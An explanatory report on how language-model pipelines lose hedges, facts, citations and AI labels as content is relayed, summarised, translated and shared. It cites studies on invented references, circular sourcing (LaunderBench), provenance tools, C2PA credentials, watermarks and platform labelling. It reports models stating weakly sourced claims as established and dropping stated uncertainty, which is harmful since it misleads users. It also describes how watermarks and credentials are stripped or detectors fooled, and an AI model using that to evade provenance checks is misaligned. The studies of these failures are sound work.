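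Readers rated the relayed sweetener texts as more credible than the originals. On a seven-point scale, credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for the hedged text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the assertive one. Readers also found the relayed texts' level of confidence more appropriate. However, the researchers had written the originals to sound unusually hedged or assertive, so readers may have preferred the relayed texts for their more natural prose. A comparison with a well-written hedged text would be fairer. The extra credibility didn't make readers more willing to use sweeteners.

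People did notice some losses. Their agreement that a text about a controversial campus speaker presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46 out of 7. People seem to spot a missing side of an argument more easily than a missing hedge.

### Translation chains

Losses can also level off after almost all of a text's factual accuracy is gone. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had two small open models translate 450 documents from English into another language and back, 100 times over. For news articles, facts disappeared roughly five times as fast through Thai as through French. The researchers suggest this is because the models had seen less Thai in training. When each round passed through two or four other languages, factual accuracy, scored out of 1, fell below 0.08 within ten rounds and reached 0.04 by the hundredth.

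One example begins with a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell off and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000. After 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation. The number stayed the same in every round while its currency and meaning changed. A count of surviving elements, like the one for the library story, can miss this kind of error.

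Mohamed and colleagues slowed the losses by lowering the temperature and using more restrictive prompts. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy slipped during the first two rounds and then held steady, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. Accuracy probably levelled off because a nearly deterministic model soon produces a text that comes back from translation unchanged, so further rounds have no effect. The models are now old and had only seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers set during training), so their rates of loss are a poor guide to current systems.

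### What the instruction asks for

Telling models to be accurate can hide how much they would otherwise change a message. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, criticises experiments whose prompts steer the result. One was a telephone game in which 15 agents were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". When the auditors removed that phrase, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster. These chains did not differ significantly from chains told to be as inaccurate as possible, but the result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.079), so it is weak evidence that the two kinds of chain behave alike.

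Another of the audit's objections is that the agents have no memory and merely rephrase each message. This is a serious problem for claims about human rumours, the audit's focus, but it matters less for software pipelines, where a model may receive only the previous message.

The objection that prompts steer the result also applies to pipelines. "Share the important parts" encourages a model to cut, while "as accurately as possible" discourages cutting. The 34% survival in the library chains is therefore a result for one story, one model and one instruction, not a general survival rate. Any instruction will push the result one way or the other, so a developer would learn most from testing the prompt their own system uses.

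### Do stronger models relay faithfully?

When told to keep everything, a strong model can lose almost nothing. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, wrote task briefs that each contained twelve invented facts, such as names, deadlines and prohibitions. A model then reissued the complete brief six times in a row, in one of five formats. DeepSeek-v4-flash kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format. It kept all of them when it wrote free prose and was told to convey every fact exactly. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, kept 61% to 82%.

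The format mattered mainly for the small model. When it used JSON, a structured data format, with a fixed set of fields, it lost 20% of the facts in the first step but less than five percentage points more over the next five steps. With precise prose, it lost 4% in the first step and another 14.5 points over the next five. Prose still preserved more facts after six steps, but the difference could be due to chance. A fixed format may therefore preserve more facts than prose only in longer chains of weak models.

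These briefs were short and stated definite facts. They included prohibitions, which is encouraging, but the study did not track hedges. Losses can be much larger in pipelines whose stages do more than restate a message. Zeng cites a study of delegated tasks in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports losses of up to 40 percentage points at handoffs between stages.

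A faithful relay also passes on mistakes. Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third step, and the wrong name was still there after the sixth in 83 to 100% of chains, depending on the format. Correct names survived about equally often. Zeng ran this test only on the small model, and nothing in the message showed that the name was wrong, so no reader could have corrected it. To recover from such an error, a later stage needs some way to work the fact out again, which is the condition named in the title of *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026).

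### Chains that can learn

Strong models correct few errors even when they have fresh evidence. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. Eight agents took turns exploring a world, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. With the two strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, a correct fact in one note was still correct in the next note 87 to 89% of the time. The next agent corrected a wrong fact only 16 to 20% of the time.

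Missing facts could also appear, because each agent explored the world for itself. This happened in about 14 to 15% of cases per note. Let k be the chance that a correct fact stays and g the chance that a missing or wrong one becomes correct. The share of correct facts then settles where gains balance losses:

p = g / (1 − k + g)

For GPT-6.1 Sol, k = 0.89 and g = 0.14 give 56%. In the experiment, the share rose from 30% after the first agent to 50% by the fifth and stayed there. A chain with its own source of evidence can improve, but the library chains had no way to recover what they lost.

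Even so, a chain of eight agents usually ended up with about as much knowledge as a single agent that had explored four times and remembered everything. Liu then let each writer read the full record of all earlier explorations, while still limiting its note to 300 characters. On the ten worlds with the largest losses, this recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for a weaker model. Asking writers to revise the inherited note or to keep a ledger of confirmed facts made little difference. For the stronger models, most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Developers can avoid much of it by storing the original record and writing each new summary from that.

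### How deployed chains compare

Few deployed pipelines resemble a chain of 100 steps with one model, one instruction and no access to the source. Many are much shorter, combine different models or let a later stage open the original document. Ghafouri and Ferrara acknowledge that real chains also mix people with machines and vary the instructions.

Long series of rewrites occur when one agent keeps summarising its own work. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a coding-agent run with 138 successive summaries. Test facts appeared in 53 of 63 summaries and then in none of the last 72.

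The later steps did the least damage in the library chains, and those are the only steps a short pipeline avoids. If the half-life is one step, the simple formula gives one hedge in eight remaining after three steps. A three-step pipeline with a similar instruction could therefore lose most of its hedges while keeping place names and sums of money intact.

Some doubts are never written down, so even a perfect relay cannot preserve them. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) found that handoffs which pass on only a finished decision hide the uncertainty behind it. Even when the wording of a doubt is preserved, it may have little effect. In *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), a better summariser kept 98% of the wording about whether a claim had been verified, up from 59%, but approvals of risky actions fell by only about ten percentage points.

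## Do citations still show where a claim came from?

A reader can recover a lost hedge by going back to the source, provided the text still has a working citation. The pharmacy assistant's answer about ibuprofen, for example, cited the leaflet in the pack. That citation, or a later version of it, can fail in four ways:

- A summary drops the citation, so the reader has nowhere to look.
- The citation points to a real page that doesn't support the claim.
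- It names a leaflet or paper that doesn't exist.
- It points to three real health sites, but all three copied the claim from one anonymous forum post.

Readers can see when a citation is missing, and they can usually catch a wrong or invented one by looking it up. Circular sourcing, where several citations rest on one origin, is harder to catch because every link works and every page supports the claim.

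### Missing and wrong citations

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had 22 broadcasters evaluate more than 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, says the answers came from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the answers, 45% had at least one significant problem. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

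The 31% combines dropped citations with wrong ones, so it doesn't show which is more common. It is also old, from tests in June and July 2025. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the tests on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still citing the 2025 figures a year after the tests. In their report, the EBU and BBC ask for citations in an agreed format, with prominent links to the original, which would help more with missing citations than with wrong ones.

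Citations that don't support their claims are hard to count, because someone has to read each cited work and compare it with the claim. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, describe real references attached to claims they don't support as more common and harder to detect than invented references. The best measurements therefore cover invented references, which a program can look up.

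### Invented references in published papers

Zhao and colleagues looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. Formatting errors and obscure sources had always kept some references from matching, so they counted only the increase over the rate before ChatGPT. They estimated that by August 2025, invented references made up 0.39% of those on the preprint server arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. The rate was 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. Assuming the trend held until December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Most of the affected papers had only a few, scattered among real ones.

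In a separate audit of PubMed Central for The Lancet, Maxim Topaz and colleagues confirmed 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the proportion of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

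*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two audits and treats both as evidence of a widespread problem. In both, the sharpest rise begins in mid-2024, but the amounts differ greatly. For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice what the Lancet audit confirmed in just over three years.

Part of the gap comes from differences in method. According to Practical Neurology, the Lancet audit covered only the open-access part of the archive and excluded references without a PubMed identifier. Its validation estimated how many of the references it flagged were actually invented, but not how many invented references it missed, so 4,046 is probably a large undercount. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues could be too high, because it would count growth in unmatched titles from any other cause as invention.

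Counting errors can easily exceed the true number of phantom citations. A first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) reported a phantom citation rate of 17% in surveys of language-model research. After rereading the reference lists of 50 surveys from their source files, the researchers revised the rate to about 0.14% and attributed the earlier figure to how they had extracted and classified the citations.

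The growth is easier to believe than any particular rate, because people who checked references by hand also found it. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing-education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found that nearly 300 papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 had at least one invented reference. Half of those papers came from the most recent meeting.

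Editors and moderators catch only some of these invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions, which still contained 85.3% of the invented references. In the Lancet audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

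### How an invented reference gains standing

Most safety properties weaken with copying, but an invented reference becomes more convincing. Google Scholar lists works that other papers cite, even if it hasn't found the works themselves. Information Matters describes how, once a few papers cite a non-existent article, a search for its title returns a result, which a careful researcher may take as confirmation that the article exists.

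The audit by Zhao and colleagues has the same weakness. They accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. This is a sensible way to avoid flagging obscure but genuine works, but the most widely copied invented references would also have passed. They did find a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no publication and exist only as citations. The Lancet team reports that some of the invented references it found already appear in systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatment.

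Williamson (2026), in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, reports that a manuscript submitted to a journal he edits cited "Education governance and datafication", a paper under his name that he had never written. A web search turned up the same title, listed with a different journal and a co-author he has worked with. According to Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026), a growing number of papers now cite the nonexistent paper.

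Some of those papers may not have copied the reference from another paper. An analysis of it, also summarised in Digital Humanities Now, argues that models combine real authors, journals and keywords in predictable patterns. Two researchers who never read each other's work could therefore get the same false title from a chatbot. Differences in the authors and journal fit that explanation, while identical details would point to copying. A count of citing papers can't distinguish copying from repeated generation by chatbots.

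Long before chatbots, authors copied references they had not read. *The mystery of the phantom reference* traces one reference to a nonexistent paper back to the author guidelines of Elsevier journals, which had made it up to illustrate the reference style. By October 2017, the Web of Science database held 398 references to this paper. Language models have made it easy to invent new references, which spread through the same copying.

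Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains that academic search tools can nearly eliminate invented references by retrieving papers from a fixed collection and copying the details from its records, rather than letting the model write the reference. A general chatbot searching the open web can't easily do this. Even with a fixed collection, the model can misstate what a real paper found.

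### Many citations, one weak origin

Citation audits usually check whether the cited page supports the claim. In a case of circular sourcing, every page would pass this check. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models detect that several pages depend on one poor source.

In each of 100 scenarios, a model received five web pages about something invented, such as the founding date of a fictional town. The pages agreed on the answer, and each showed which of the others it cited. All the citations led back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum guess, an unsourced wiki edit or a piece of satire. The pages either formed a chain, all cited the origin directly, or split into two branches that seemed separate but shared a hidden origin. The model had to answer a question and say how well established the answer was. It failed if it presented the claim as established with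 no real caveat about its sourcing.

A model that doubted everything would never fail this test, so for 96 of the scenarios, Jiao and colleagues also built a control in which at least two independent primary records supported the same claim. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers, and its decisions on "established" matched the majority verdict of five human annotators for all 72 answers sampled.

| Model | Weak claims called established | Sound controls called established | Links only: one shared origin | Links only: two origins |
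|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53 | 62 |
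| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0 | 50 |

The last two columns come from a separate test and give the number of claims called established out of 100.

Seven models presented 29 to 96% of the weak claims as established, and the other five 0 to 5%. Those five still accepted most of the sound controls, so general caution doesn't explain their low rates. The six models with the highest rates appealed to agreement between sources in 79% of their failed answers, counting pages without checking whether they were independent. A visible hub was easier to spot than a chain. GPT-4.1 failed on 33 of 34 chains but only 7 of 33 hubs.

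In the main test, the weak and sound pages differed in their wording as well as their links. A model could therefore have achieved a low failure rate by following the links, or just by reading a forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. To find out which, Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 more pairs of scenarios with every page in the same neutral style. The two versions in each pair differed only in two citation links, so that the pages rested on one shared origin in one version and on two independent origins in the other.

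Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus changed their answers decisively. Claude Haiku and Sonnet had almost never failed the main test, but here they called 68 and 53 of the shared-origin claims established, so their earlier restraint must have come mainly from the wording of the weak page. Four models accepted nearly everything in both versions, though they may still have noticed the links. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the single origin in 84 of 100 cases, yet it had called 98 of the same 100 claims established.

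The researchers then reworded the origin pages so that their author described the figure as a personal guess. After that, no model classified more than 4 of 100 claims as established, even when there were two independent origins. Most models therefore protect users from circular sourcing only while the text still includes an admission of doubt.

Earlier steps in a chain often remove such admissions. In a small pilot with 30 scenarios, Jiao and colleagues varied how many pages kept an explicit caveat. When every page had it, neither GPT-4o-mini nor Claude Haiku called any claim established. When the search results left out the original source and contained only confident copies, GPT-4o-mini called the claim established in 23 scenarios and Haiku in 5. So when one rewrite drops a hedge, copies of that rewrite can look like several sources that agree.

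### Where the judgement gets lost

In another experiment, a model wrote a short briefing from the five pages, then answered the question from the briefing alone. Jiao and colleagues also had each model fill in a provenance label with fixed choices, such as "independent primary sources" or "circular reporting". The table shows results for the 100 weak claims.

| Model | Labelled weak or circular | Called established, from briefing alone | Called established, with its own label attached | Called established, with Claude Opus's label |
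|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

When asked, GPT-4o labelled 97 of the 100 weak cases correctly. But 76 of the 100 answers written from its own briefing called the claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's label reduced that to 3, the same three cases it had mislabelled.

The judgement seems to be lost between reading and writing, whether the model is writing an answer or a briefing, unless something forces the model to state it. Jiao and colleagues conclude that it is lost in the handoff, not in the model, but the handoff can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o failed on 72 of the same claims when it answered directly from the pages, and the briefing added only four failures.

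Asking for a label may also prompt a judgement that the model would not otherwise have made, since listing "circular reporting" as an option is a hint. The hint doesn't simply make GPT-4o more suspicious, because the model also labelled all 96 sound controls correctly. But an ordinary briefing may lack the warning because the model never considered whether the reporting was circular, rather than because it left out a judgement it had already made. In both cases, the remedy for a developer is to require the label.

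With the label from Claude Opus, the four models accepted all 384 sound claims and called none of the 400 weak ones established. The label worked equally well as a fixed English sentence or a structured data field. When Opus was instead told to write its own prose briefing explaining how the claim was grounded, the models still rejected every weak claim but accepted only 344 of the 384 sound ones, because the prose sometimes added unnecessary doubts. The label seems to work better because no model rewrites it.

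Wrong labels do as much harm as correct ones do good, so the choice of labeller matters. When one labeller tried by Jiao and colleagues mistook 41 weak cases for independent sources, the four models called 159 of the resulting 164 claims established. Nine of the 20 models they tried as labellers got every weak and sound case right, including cheap ones such as GPT-5 mini. Mistral 7B also caught every weak case, but it accepted only one of the 96 sound ones.

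### How far the LaunderBench results reach

Invented claims stop models from answering from memory, and they let the researchers know exactly where each claim came from. They also make the percentages hard to apply elsewhere. GPT-4o-mini's failure rate was 96% on the main scenarios, which Claude Opus wrote, but 37% and 47% on smaller sets written by o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, respectively. The five models with low rates never failed on either smaller set. The difference between strong and weak performers therefore looks more reliable than any single rate.

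Claude Sonnet rejected 13 sound controls partly because the pages' invented web addresses used placeholder domains. It accepted 94 of 96 once the researchers removed the instructions about judging the strength of the evidence.

Jiao and colleagues also collected 20 real cases of circular reporting, including the false story that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster. Given only pages that repeated each claim, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 claims as established, and Claude Opus presented one. Opus sometimes recalled the debunking from its training, so its result is weaker evidence of how it handles sources. For ten of the cases, the researchers then added the unsourced Wikipedia edit that had started the story. GPT-4o-mini still presented seven of those claims as established, treating the edit as another source that agreed.

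Every LaunderBench page shows what it cites. Real websites often copy without linking to the source, so a deployed system would first have to use dates and similar wording to work out which site copied which. Each handoff also carried only one claim, while a research report may contain hundreds. These results don't show how common circular sourcing is on the open web.

Jiao and colleagues collected the answers in June and July 2026, when several of the worst performers were already old. The panel includes no GPT-6 model. A newer flagship model might do as well as GPT-5.5, but developers often use cheaper models for the reading and summarising in a pipeline. Cheaper models vary widely. GPT-5 mini presented none of the weak claims as established, while o4-mini, another small reasoning model, presented 32% of them that way.

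### Tools that trace single claims

*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026) points out that a language model doesn't record which documents its words came from. A tool therefore has to reconstruct the connection, and most tools cite something longer than a sentence. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found that 43% cited whole documents, 40% paragraphs and only 12% single sentences. Few readers will check a claim if its citation links to a whole 30-page report.

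Asking the model which sentences it used is a simple way to trace an answer to its source, but it often fails. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, had three models name the sentences behind given answers, then asked the same question again with only those sentences. This reproduced the original answer in 65% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. When it didn't, the named sentences may still have been relevant, because the model could have left out just one that mattered. But a person checking the answer would still have to go back to the whole document.

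Lin and colleagues propose a stricter standard. Let T be the full text, Q the question, L the model and P a selection of sentences from T. P is verifiable provenance if

L(P, Q) ≡ L(T, Q)

where ≡ means that the two answers are the same or equivalent. P is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. The simplest way to find such a P is to delete sentences one at a time and ask again after each deletion. On documents averaging 9,000 tokens (word fragments), that took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as the original question. Their system, BLIP, narrows the text down faster, at a cost close to that of asking the question once.

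BLIP guarantees that the model can reproduce its answer from the selected sentences, although another model often has to judge whether two answers are equivalent, and such judges were right about 94% of the time in the researchers' tests. BLIP can show which passage an answer depends on, but not whether the passage is reliable or the answer is true. If the model misreads a sentence, it will probably misread it again, and if a page copied a guess from a forum, the model will reproduce that guess perfectly.

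Better provenance also has to change what people do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits an AI answer and its source papers into separate claims, then marks which claims the papers support and which points the answer left out. In a test with 26 researchers, the interface lowered their trust in the model compared with ordinary citations, but it didn't change how much of the AI-written text they kept when editing. The participants worked under time pressure, and some found the extra detail cluttered. The models in LaunderBench, by contrast, followed a provenance label almost every time, even when it was wrong.

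## Do AI labels and watermarks stay with content that is copied and shared?

An AI label, unlike a citation, tells readers only that a machine made or altered the content. This information can be in a visible label, in signed metadata inside the file or in an invisible watermark. Ordinary sharing often removes the visible label and the metadata. Image watermarks are more likely to survive, but text watermarks weaken when someone quotes a short passage, translates the text or rewrites it.

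All three record where content came from, not whether it is true or harmless. The pharmacy assistant's answer about ibuprofen should carry the same AI label whether its advice is sound or dangerously wrong.

### Visible labels

A visible label can be part of the picture or part of the page around it. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes both kinds. OpenAI put a transparent logo on clips from Sora, its video app. The logo is in the frames, so copies and screen recordings include it, though cropping may remove it. When the Post uploaded a Sora clip to YouTube, the platform added "Altered or synthetic content" to the video's description. That label is on YouTube's page, so a saved copy of the clip doesn't include it.

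Some AI content is unlabelled from the start. In 2025, Sora's "pro" customers could download some videos without the logo, and the version for software developers added neither the logo nor the metadata.

### Signed metadata

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for attaching a signed history to a file. Products usually call the result Content Credentials. Based on the account in the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, the process for an AI-generated picture works roughly like this:

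1. The program that makes the picture writes assertions about it, such as "a trained AI model created this", and adds its own name.
2. It calculates a hash of the file, which is a short code computed from the file's bytes. Changing even one byte gives a different hash.
3. It bundles the assertions and the hash into a claim, signs the claim with a secret key and stores everything in the file as a manifest.

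A verifier recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks up whether a trusted authority vouches for the signer. If these checks succeed, the manifest belongs to this file and nobody has altered it since signing. The manifest's assertions could still be false. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) describes C2PA as a declarative system, in which the signature shows who made a statement but not whether it is true.

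The hash also explains why so many copies lack a valid credential. Let x be the original bytes and h = H(x) the hash in the manifest. When a website compresses the picture to save space, it writes new bytes x′, and

H(x′) ≠ h

even if nobody can see a difference. If the website keeps the old manifest, the check fails, and if it drops the manifest, there is nothing to check. A screenshot is a new picture of the screen, so it never had the manifest. Only a byte-for-byte copy keeps the credential valid without further work.

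Software that supports C2PA can avoid the loss by recording its own change and signing the new version. The standard also allows "soft bindings", which match a picture to its record by a visual fingerprint or a watermark instead of by its exact bytes. Soft bindings tolerate re-encoding, but Nemecek and colleagues warn that an attacker can make one picture match another's record.

Text pasted from a chat window cannot carry a manifest, so the EU's Code of Practice calls for only a watermark on free-form text. It calls for two layers of marking on pictures, audio, video and documents such as PDFs.

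### Invisible watermarks

An image watermark is a pattern of very small changes to the pixels. Nemecek and colleagues tested Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta that hides 256 bits (ones and zeros) in a picture. The detector reads 256 bits back and counts how many match the expected sequence. The researchers counted the watermark as present if at least 75% matched, so the detector can misread up to 64 bits and still find it. An unmarked picture should match about half the bits by chance. If each of its bits were a coin toss, fewer than one such picture in a hundred trillion would reach 75%.

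Text can be watermarked through the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of the SynthID-Text technique, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model generates text one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, both "overcast" and "grey" are fine. The model normally uses a random number to choose between them, but with the watermark the choice depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. Someone with the key can later check how well the words match the choices it would have produced. The pattern is in the words themselves, not in hidden characters, so copying and pasting the text preserves all of it.

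A simplified calculation shows why short excerpts are a problem. Suppose ordinary text agrees with the key in 50% of its free word choices and watermarked text agrees in 60% (an invented figure). Over n free choices, watermarked text exceeds the chance level by an average of

z = (0.6 − 0.5) n / (0.5 √n) = 0.2 √n

standard deviations.

| Free word choices | Average score of watermarked text (z) | Chance that ordinary text scores as high |
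|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 16% |
| 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 400 | 4 | 0.003% |
| 900 | 6 | About one in a billion |

In this example, a detector could identify an article with 400 free choices with confidence, but a verbatim quotation containing 25 of them would look much like any human sentence.

Rewriting weakens the pattern in another way. If an editor chooses half of the words again, the text agrees with the key about 55% of the time and the score halves. The score can fall further because the check on each word also depends on the words just before it, so changing one word can disrupt the checks on the words that follow.

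Besides length, a watermark's strength depends on how many of the words could have been different. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that names Isaac Newton's most famous work, where "Principia" has to be followed by "Mathematica", so the watermark has no effect on that word. Factual passages and computer code contain many words like this, so a list of doses could have a weaker mark than a story of the same length.

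The ibuprofen answer is about 50 words long. United Nations University notes that the Code's glossary excludes text under 200 tokens, so the assistant's provider would not have to watermark it.

### What platforms kept and displayed

The Post tested whether platforms preserve metadata. Its reporters posted a Sora clip to eight platforms using default settings. The clip had Content Credentials that included the phrase "Created using Generative AI". No platform kept the credentials on the video or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip wasn't real, but viewers had to click to open the description containing the disclosure, which didn't mention AI. One clip can't give a reliable rate, but the failure on all eight platforms suggests that removing credentials was normal practice at the time.

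Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, measured how often platforms label AI content. In its first audit, from October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

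For a second audit in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, analysed the results to work out which metadata each platform reads.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What the platform recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from OpenAI and Google, but not Meta AI's content |
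| Pinterest | 67% | Content from OpenAI and Meta AI, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI, but not Meta AI's images |
| TikTok | About 33% | Not Meta AI's images |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta AI's images |

LinkedIn and Pinterest probably both scored 67% because each recognised content from two of the three companies, which would give that score if Indicator posted similar amounts from each. Each platform missed the third company's content because it does not read that company's metadata format. OpenAI and Google both record the AI origin in a C2PA manifest, but they use different versions of the standard, and Pinterest reads only OpenAI's. Meta AI writes the same information into an older kind of photo metadata, which LinkedIn does not read. Instagram seems to read the older kind but not C2PA, although its owner, Meta, sits on the C2PA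 steering committee.

IPTC recommends that AI companies write the information in both places. If they did, LinkedIn and Pinterest could probably label nearly everything in a test like this one without changing their software. Instagram has more to fix, since it failed to label some of the images whose metadata it apparently can read. Indicator also found that the device used for the upload affected whether a label appeared.

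A platform can display a label and still remove the metadata behind it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the C2PA effort, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. Indicator uploaded new files with their original metadata, but someone who saves a picture from one platform and posts it on another may be uploading a file that has already lost its metadata. The audit's rates are therefore likely to be too high for content that has been reshared a few times, unless the second platform also looks for a watermark.

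Both kinds of test also predate the European and Californian rules that took effect in August 2026, and platforms may have changed their practices since then.

### How watermarks fare under ordinary handling

For pictures, the evidence is encouraging. Nemecek and colleagues watermarked 500 AI-generated images and altered each one in three ways that are common online:

- JPEG compression at quality 80
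- a 10% crop, resized to the original dimensions
- a simulated screenshot, in which they shrank the picture to 75%, compressed it more heavily and enlarged it again

Their system, which checks metadata and watermark together, classified all 3,500 images in the study correctly. To do that, it had to find the watermark in all 1,500 altered copies.

That result covers one watermark and fairly gentle changes, applied one at a time. A picture that people crop, post, screenshot and repost goes through several changes in a row. Google's SynthID, which marks images as well as text, could do better or worse. The researchers also review evidence that determined attackers can remove many image watermarks.

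Anthropic describes what weakens its text watermark but gives no detection rates. Light editing probably leaves some of the watermark in place, while a complete rewrite removes it. Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation or mixing with other writing can make the watermark undetectable. For six older Claude models, it may also be unreliable when a developer changes sampling settings such as temperature.

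When Claude rewrites a text, it adds a new watermark because it chooses the words, so the watermark is a poor guide to where the ideas came from. If a person writes a press release and asks Claude to translate it, the translation is watermarked. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns communications teams about this. If Claude writes a report and another company's model summarises it, the summary may contain almost none of Claude's watermark, and a detector with Claude's key can't recognise the other company's. When several models process a text in turn, its watermark is therefore mostly evidence of which model last chose the words.

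When Claude proofreads someone's text, whether a watermark can be detected depends on how much Claude changes. Anthropic expects a light edit to leave too few of Claude's own words for detection. It also says that a watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

A watermark that survives is useful only to someone who can check it. Anthropic currently offers its text detector to selected groups, including regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six and fooled five of them. IPTC (2026) notes that fact-checkers have to upload a picture to each AI company's detector in turn. They also need to check more than one signal, because a picture can have both valid metadata that mentions only human editing and a watermark that identifies it as AI-generated.

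Even if watermarks always survived copying, a missing one would be weak evidence that an image was not made by AI. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used labelling standards like C2PA.

### What the law asks

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that machines can detect. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as technically feasible. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply.

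The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and the European Commission says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. The Code's list of ordinary operations that marks should withstand includes screenshots, paraphrasing and repeated translation, as well as compression and cropping. Anthropic, a signatory, promises less than this for its text watermark. The Code allows for this difference by requiring marks to withstand these operations only "to the extent technically feasible", and it sets no minimum detection rate. It also says that watermarks in free-form text may be less reliable, and lets companies restrict access to the detectors for that reason.

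The Code does more to preserve marks inside AI systems than on social media. When a signatory's system edits a picture that has metadata it recognises, it must keep the existing marking where feasible. Preserving metadata is optional for signatories that run a platform or search engine, which are only "encouraged" to do it. Yet the Post found the metadata disappearing on platforms. Signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, which should reduce how often fact-checkers have to upload the same file.

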